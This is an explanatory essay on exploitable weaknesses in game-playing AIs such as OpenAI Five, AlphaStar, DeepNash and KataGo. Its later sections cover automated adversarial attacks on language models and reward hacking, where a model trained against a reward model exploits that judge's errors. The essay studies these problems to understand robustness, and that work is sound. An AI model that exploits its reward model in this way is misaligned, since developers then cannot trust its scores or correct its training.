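Berner and colleagues count 29 teams that beat OpenAI Five at least once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and only three others won three in a row. (These counts don't quite agree with the reported total of 42 losses, since they would require at least 44.) ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the most successful team won its ten games in a row by split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack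 in separate parts of the map and avoid a battle between the full teams. That probably worked because OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles. It is less clear how the other three teams won.

There was a repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five, but it required a well-coordinated team. According to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, OpenAI said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots.

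Four days of human play are a limited test, though. GamesBeat reported that players spent an average of two and a half hours against OpenAI Five, and that the most persistent spent nearly 30. People had played KataGo for years before a trained adversary exposed its trouble with rings of stones. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on OpenAI Five.

### AlphaStar and its league

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and scout for an enemy they mostly can't see. DeepMind (2019) estimated that a player has about 10^26 legal actions at any moment. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar played private matches against two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), and won each match 5–0.

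MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game on 24 January 2019. He flew a transport with a few units to AlphaStar's base, unloaded them to attack, and picked them up when AlphaStar's army came home to defend. When the army set out again, he came back. A human player would soon have left some suitable defenders behind, but AlphaStar kept moving most of its army back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls this a blatant failure by AlphaStar to manage its units sensibly.

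This version of AlphaStar also had to view the map more like a human does, which may have weakened it. But the earlier results probably overstated the program's strength, because the professionals had never faced its style before. TLO made this point on Twitter when he defended MaNa's play (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

The agents in those matches already came from a league, a group of agents that trained against one another. In the version that DeepMind described in *Nature* later that year, the members of the league had three different roles:

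- **Main agents** trained to beat every kind of opponent, including their own past versions.
- **Main exploiters** trained only against the main agents and didn't need to play well against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

DeepMind periodically reset exploiters to a network that imitated human players, so that the exploiters would look for new weaknesses. The main agents then trained against the strategies the exploiters had found. In DeepMind's comparisons, adding the exploiters raised the main agents' rating and made the league as a whole harder to beat.

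The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the public server, and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It played at a professional level, but not above the best humans. Its ranking is also weak evidence of how hard it was to exploit, because it played anonymously and opponents could not practise against one fixed agent.

### Stratego

Stratego hides even more information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, reveals a piece only when it fights, and tries to capture the enemy's flag. Each side has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, which makes the methods that worked for poker impractical.

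DeepMind trained its Stratego program, DeepNash (2022), with a method that aims for an equilibrium without storing a table. The method penalises the program for moving away from a reference strategy, which stops it from cycling between strategies. Once learning settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In small games, this provably converges to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues did not measure DeepNash's exploitability, because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable.

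One weakness that DeepNash's developers could describe exactly was that its network gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders. If the chance of a blunder is 0.1 per cent per turn, the chance of at least one in 300 turns is 26 per cent, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. The developers made DeepNash drop moves with a probability below 3 per cent.

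The developers also added a two-step check for obvious mistakes and a rule to help the program retain information revealed by earlier moves. Neither addition significantly improved the program's results against a copy that lacked it, but both seemed to prevent errors that the developers had seen in games against people.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, enough for third place. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most top players had left the site by then, and that the opponents had no reason to look for exploits because they didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players.

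Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, and spent less than $8,000 on computing. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The researchers told him the program would not adapt to him and paid him extra for every win and draw, so he had the time and the incentive to find a weakness. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen.

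He had even more practice in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces per side, where he first played 50 games against Ataraxos without search. Ataraxos with search still beat him by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws.

One experiment with Ataraxos shows how search can create a weakness. The program searches by playing out possible continuations, with its own network choosing moves for both sides, and a penalty keeps its final choice close to the network's original strategy. Without that penalty, its rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved with no search. The search had found moves that worked against the network's own play but not against other opponents.

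Nobody appears to have measured how exploitable either program is. Occasional losses are a poor measure of this, because strong play in hidden-information games involves taking risks. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for the real-time strategy game Generals.io that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It is clearly better than they are, yet it lost about a quarter of its games against one and over a third against the other. It learned by plain self-play, so a league isn't necessary for superhuman results. However, these scores don't show how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

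### Would these methods have prevented the failures in Go?

A league with exploiters is the most likely of these methods to have helped in Go. A main exploiter has the same task as the adversaries that beat KataGo, except that its target keeps learning. It could have found ring attacks during KataGo's training and supplied the examples that self-play lacked. Adding older versions as opponents, as OpenAI Five did, is simpler but would probably have helped little, because KataGo's older networks also misevaluate rings.

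Training KataGo in a league would have taken a lot of computation. Training the cyclic adversary alone took 14 per cent as much as training KataGo, and that was against a version of KataGo that did not change. The nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues resembled a small league with one exploiter at a time, and new adversaries still beat the resulting program. A full league would train several exploiters at once and might find more varied attacks, but it would protect the engine only against those attacks and any similar enough for the engine to generalise to. Perolat and colleagues note that methods of this kind may need an exponentially large number of strategies to represent perfect play.

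Equilibrium methods mainly stop a program from cycling between strategies and from becoming predictable, which is a different problem from KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player never needs to play at random. Counterfactual regret minimisation would correct the misjudgement if it could store every Go position in a table, which is impossible. A version that replaced the table with a neural network could misjudge rings as KataGo does.

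The poker programs failed for a similar reason. They came close to an equilibrium in a simplified game that treated some different hands as the same, and their opponents won by exploiting the differences it ignored. If a Go network treats a vulnerable ring like a safe group, a better learning rule alone won't teach it to tell them apart. Nobody appears to have trained a Go engine of KataGo's strength in a league with exploiters, so it is unknown how many ring attacks would still work against such an engine.

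## What the failures show about learned understanding and about AI outside games

People have concluded from these failures that engines do not understand their games as humans do, and that AI systems outside games may stay unreliable however capable they become. Both conclusions have critics, and recent tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide direct evidence on the second.

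### Concepts and rules of thumb

A person who knows what "connected" means in Go can apply the idea to any shape, even one they have never seen. People can do the same with the idea of "no way through" in a blocked chess position. One view is that engines have only rules of thumb that fit common positions, so they go wrong in rare ones that people find easy.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and sceptic of current AI, wrote *David beats Go-liath* after Kellin Pelrine's wins against a KataGo bot. He had long wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on a massive amount of data. He wrote that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the layers of a network, not conceptual depth. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a co-author of the research behind the attack Pelrine used, who said people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

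The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the related argument that language models perform unevenly because of the limits of networks trained to mimic human language. That can't explain the failures in Go, because KataGo learned by playing against itself. If the two kinds of failure share a cause, it must be something more general about how networks learn from examples.

The strongest evidence for the argument is how little teaching a person needs to stop the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that people who understand the attack can easily tell a novice how to stop it, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time. Engines that had trained on many games decided by rings still lost to new versions of the attack. The comparison somewhat favors people, since a novice already has language and a lifetime's experience of fences and loops.

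One reply is that people have blind spots too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 315 questions that seemed easy for people and that at least one AI model had got wrong. Four people answered each question without help, and 80.3 per cent of their answers were right. On one question about an event that never happened, three of the four named a real treaty.

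People also found different things difficult. They did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, with 76 per cent correct, and best on questions about images, with 84 per cent. The 18 models tested had the opposite order, with 98 per cent on the mathematical tasks and 83 per cent on images. (The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable.)

So a system can fail where people succeed without being worse at reasoning in general. But many of the human errors look like slips that people would correct on a second look, whereas KataGo still chose losing moves when it used a billion visits to reanalyze positions it had lost.

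Another reply is that engines have concepts people lack. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) describes an attempt to divide a Go value network's estimate into the effects of particular combinations of stones. Professional-level players recognised some of the patterns, such as a white stone that adds little because of the stones around it. Others confused them. For example, the network rated one trio of stones as good for White and another, which shared two of those stones, as good for Black.

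Such a pattern could be a concept that people have not discovered or an error that no opponent has exploited yet, and the players' confusion doesn't show which. Comparing engines helps only partly. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* checks KataGo's predictions against Leela Zero's to rule out quirks of a single engine, but both engines misjudge rings, so they can agree on a wrong prediction.

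### Whether KataGo found a natural abstraction

An inaccurate concept may still count as a concept. Users of the forum LessWrong debated this in connection with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners end up with some of the same concepts. For example, they would learn "tree" rather than a slightly different concept that someone could define.

Liberties and living groups seemed ideal candidates for concepts a program would learn, because Go has simple rules and few basic ideas. The person who started the debate had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned these concepts properly, and took the ring attack as evidence against the hypothesis. One reader argued that, contrary to the hypothesis, KataGo seemed to have learned something that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for a far weaker player to exploit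 and win.

Another reader replied that a network could learn either of two simple concepts, the true count of a group's liberties or the running total in David Wu's theory, which counts a ring's liberties more than once. The true count is more elegant mathematically, but the running total takes less memory to calculate. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of linked points. If they forget to keep a list of the points already visited, the code works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Rings are so rare in ordinary Go that a small difference in how easy the two concepts are to learn could decide which one a network learns.

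This exchange assumed that Wu's theory is right, which nobody has confirmed. If the theory is right, the reply explains KataGo's error but also weakens the hypothesis, because it makes what counts as a natural concept depend on how the learner calculates.

A further comment was that the attack makes sense in human terms, since it involves a living group, a surrounded group and a race to capture. The adversary could instead have won with odd moves that KataGo answered badly for no identifiable reason. People can describe the error neatly, which suggests that KataGo's concept is close to the human one. The experiments with broken rings support this, since changing a single stone often changed a badly wrong evaluation.

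The person who started the debate thought KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. Later attempts to defend Go engines gave a result somewhere in between. Every defended engine lost to new adversaries, but most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring attack.

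### The argument from Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues draw a broader conclusion about robustness, by which they mean good performance even in the worst case. Their argument has three steps:

1. Go is an especially favourable setting for building a robust system.
2. Go engines are not robust, even after researchers tried several defences.
3. Greater ability alone is therefore unlikely to make AI systems robust in other settings.

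"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" gives several reasons for considering Go a favourable setting for defending AI against attack. Go engines are much further ahead of people than most AI systems are in their own fields. An opponent can make only legal moves, and the defenders knew which kind of attack they had to stop. Go is also a contest by nature, so an engine need not give up ordinary strength to become harder to exploit, and a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit. In image recognition, accuracy and resistance to attack can conflict, because a program may gain accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker can easily change.

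Some of these advantages are smaller than they seem. An opponent in Go can make only one move at a time, but has more than a hundred turns to steer the game. The engine can't decline to continue or ask a person for help, and it can lose the game if one group is captured. Many systems outside games can stop or ask for help, and their mistakes are often easier to undo.

A more basic objection is that Go engines are unusually narrow. KataGo is trained only on Go, while a language model learns from text about a huge range of situations and so may have learned concepts that apply to rare cases. This objection has some merit, because engines probably misjudge rings mainly for lack of examples. But a system with broader uses also encounters many more kinds of unusual situation, and the results from Go can't show which effect is larger.

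Whether Go engines count as robust depends on the standard. Tseng and colleagues mainly ask whether a system is human-robust, and their formal definition can apply outside games. In it, an all-knowing observer picks certain decisions and hands them to a person of ordinary skill, a concept borrowed from patent law. The system is not human-robust if that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result without hindsight.

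The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already doomed, which wastes moves but can stop an attack by accident. They lose that protection once they learn the captures are unnecessary.

The definition slightly favours the person, because being asked to take over hints that the decision matters. But the lack of such a hint doesn't explain the Go engines' failures. Researchers picked out critical positions for KataGo and gave it far more search than usual, and it still failed in many of them.

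Critics also object that the attackers had an unrealistic advantage, since they could play against a frozen engine as often as they liked. A program that could query the simulated Magnus Carlsen from the LessWrong debate millions of times would probably find ways to beat him, yet few people would conclude that Carlsen doesn't understand chess.

The person who started the debate agreed that such a program would find flaws, but expected that only another elite player could use them. This is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment. Still, it shows how KataGo is unusual, because the program that exploits it loses to novices.

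The amount of computation used in an attack also matters, because anyone with enough computation to train an equally strong engine can expect to win half their games against the original. The attackers usually needed only a fraction of that amount, and they often won far more than half their games.

Real attackers sometimes have this advantage. Anyone who downloads an AI model can test it without limit, and their copy won't learn from the attempts. By contrast, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict queries and update the model when it notices an attack. The objection therefore limits the argument mainly to systems that attackers can study at length, which include every model with public weights.

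One game can't establish a rule for all AI, even if Go engines are as favourable a case and as fragile as Tseng and colleagues think. One of the researchers behind the original attack recalled that, before the project, about half the people who commented thought finding such a weakness was extremely unlikely, and about half thought it was so obvious that there was no point in looking. He came away thinking that robustness improves less with scale than he had expected. Experiments on other systems are needed to find out whether that holds outside games.

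### Language models under attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including two of the Go researchers, Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave, tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They used Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models of many sizes and trained most of them for simple tasks such as recognising spam. They then ran automated attacks and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

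The effect of a model's size on its resistance to attack depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, which had 7.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest, which had about 12 billion. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

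Larger models learned more from each example when the researchers trained them on attacks, but training them took more computation. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. The tested models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the trend matters more than the success rates.

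Reasoning models allow a closer comparison with search in Go because they can spend more computation on a problem before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think. Many kinds of attack then succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. The models had no special training against the attacks. They did better than KataGo, which still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary at ten million visits.

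Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning could also make smaller open models more robust. But when an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, lengthening it consistently made the models less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. The Go results fit this idea only partly. After nine rounds of training on ring attacks, an engine could defeat two new adversaries by searching more, but extra search helped much less against its strongest adversary.

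### Consistency on easy questions

A system can also be unreliable when nobody is attacking it. To test this, Kelly and colleagues wrote four close variants of each of their 315 questions. They dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had answered correctly, along with its variants, and removed unclear ones. They then cut one variant from each remaining set, which left 136 sets of four questions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers estimated its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row, four to each version of a question.

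The last column of the table shows what that chance would be if a model were equally likely to fail on every attempt.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries | All 16, if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
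| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All five models did better than the prediction in the last column because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

This differs from KataGo's trouble with rings. Most of the four-question families that gave the 12 best models trouble contained only one question that they ever got wrong, whereas a model that lacked a concept should usually fail on all four versions. Different models often failed on the same question, though, just as Go engines from different developers share the weakness with rings. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, while the other three caused few errors.

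Two other findings resemble the failures in games more closely. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. More reasoning also helped much less on visual tasks than on mathematical ones. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its chance of being right on all 16 tries fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual tasks. If a model misperceives an image, thinking longer may just mean reasoning from the same mistake, much as a Go engine's search relies on a value network that misjudges the ring.

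The more able models were also more reliable in this test. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than version 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 92.4 per cent of the questions correctly on all 16 tries, compared with 83.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The test can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of any training aimed at consistency. It also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a failure.

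In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Although the models had become far more capable, their reliability improved only moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on more open-ended ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still affected many of them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

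Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure consistency. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of the outcome as

(2p − 1)²

A model that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. If the failing model improves until it succeeds four times in five, its score falls to 0.36. This helps separate consistency from ability, but a lower score doesn't always mean a less useful model. Kelly and colleagues give credit only for correct answers, so their measure normally rises with ability.

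Together, these studies support a modest version of Tseng and colleagues' conclusion. More capable language models are often more reliable, but the improvement is uneven and depends on the task. The studies don't show that robustness is harder to achieve outside Go, and the consistency tests involve no opponent looking for the worst case.

### Training one system against another's judgement

An AI system can also face something like an adversary during training. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which they would prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

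A language model trained against a reward model is in a similar situation to the adversary trained against KataGo. The adversary was rewarded for winning, and exploiting KataGo's errors turned out to be an easier way to win than playing good Go. The language model is rewarded for a high score, which it can get either by giving a better answer or by exploiting an error in the reward model. Researchers call the second reward hacking.

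A judge with high average accuracy can still mislead a system that searches for the highest score. Suppose a judge scores 9,999 out of 10,000 possible answers correctly but scores the remaining one, which is worthless, highest of all. Someone who checks answers at random will almost never notice the error, but a system that finds the highest-scoring answer will choose the worthless one every time.

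The same judge can be adequate for other purposes. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers to their test. When a second model checked the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3 per cent as possibly correct. The models taking the test were not being trained on the grader's scores, so occasional errors had little effect on the results.

Some researchers doubt that reward hacking of this kind is a serious problem. In an online discussion of the Go attack, one reader argued that people can keep comparing new answers and use the results to correct the reward model. Its errors would then mainly increase the amount of human feedback developers need. Developers can also penalise the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits its ability to find the reward model's errors.

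One of the Go researchers largely accepted this for ordinary training, where people can recognise a bad answer. He thought that at worst the model would move from one trick to the next, making it useless but probably not dangerous. He was more concerned that the amount of feedback needed might grow very quickly as tasks became harder. He also saw a greater problem where people cannot judge the answers, because they could no longer correct the reward model.

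The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go give both sides some support. The engine quickly learned to stop each attack, as the reader's argument implies, but the next version of the attack still succeeded. These results don't show how often the same thing would happen in training a language model. The Go adversary started from random play and was rewarded only for winning, whereas a language model starts with habits learned from human text and may be penalised for abandoning them.

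The researcher suggested that a judge might not need to be right about everything if it could recognise unfamiliar answers and flag them for people or a more careful procedure to examine. That may be easier than building a judge with no exploitable errors, but he thought the problem of reliably detecting unfamiliar answers was far from solved. KataGo, for example, usually remained more than 99 per cent confident while it was losing its ring.
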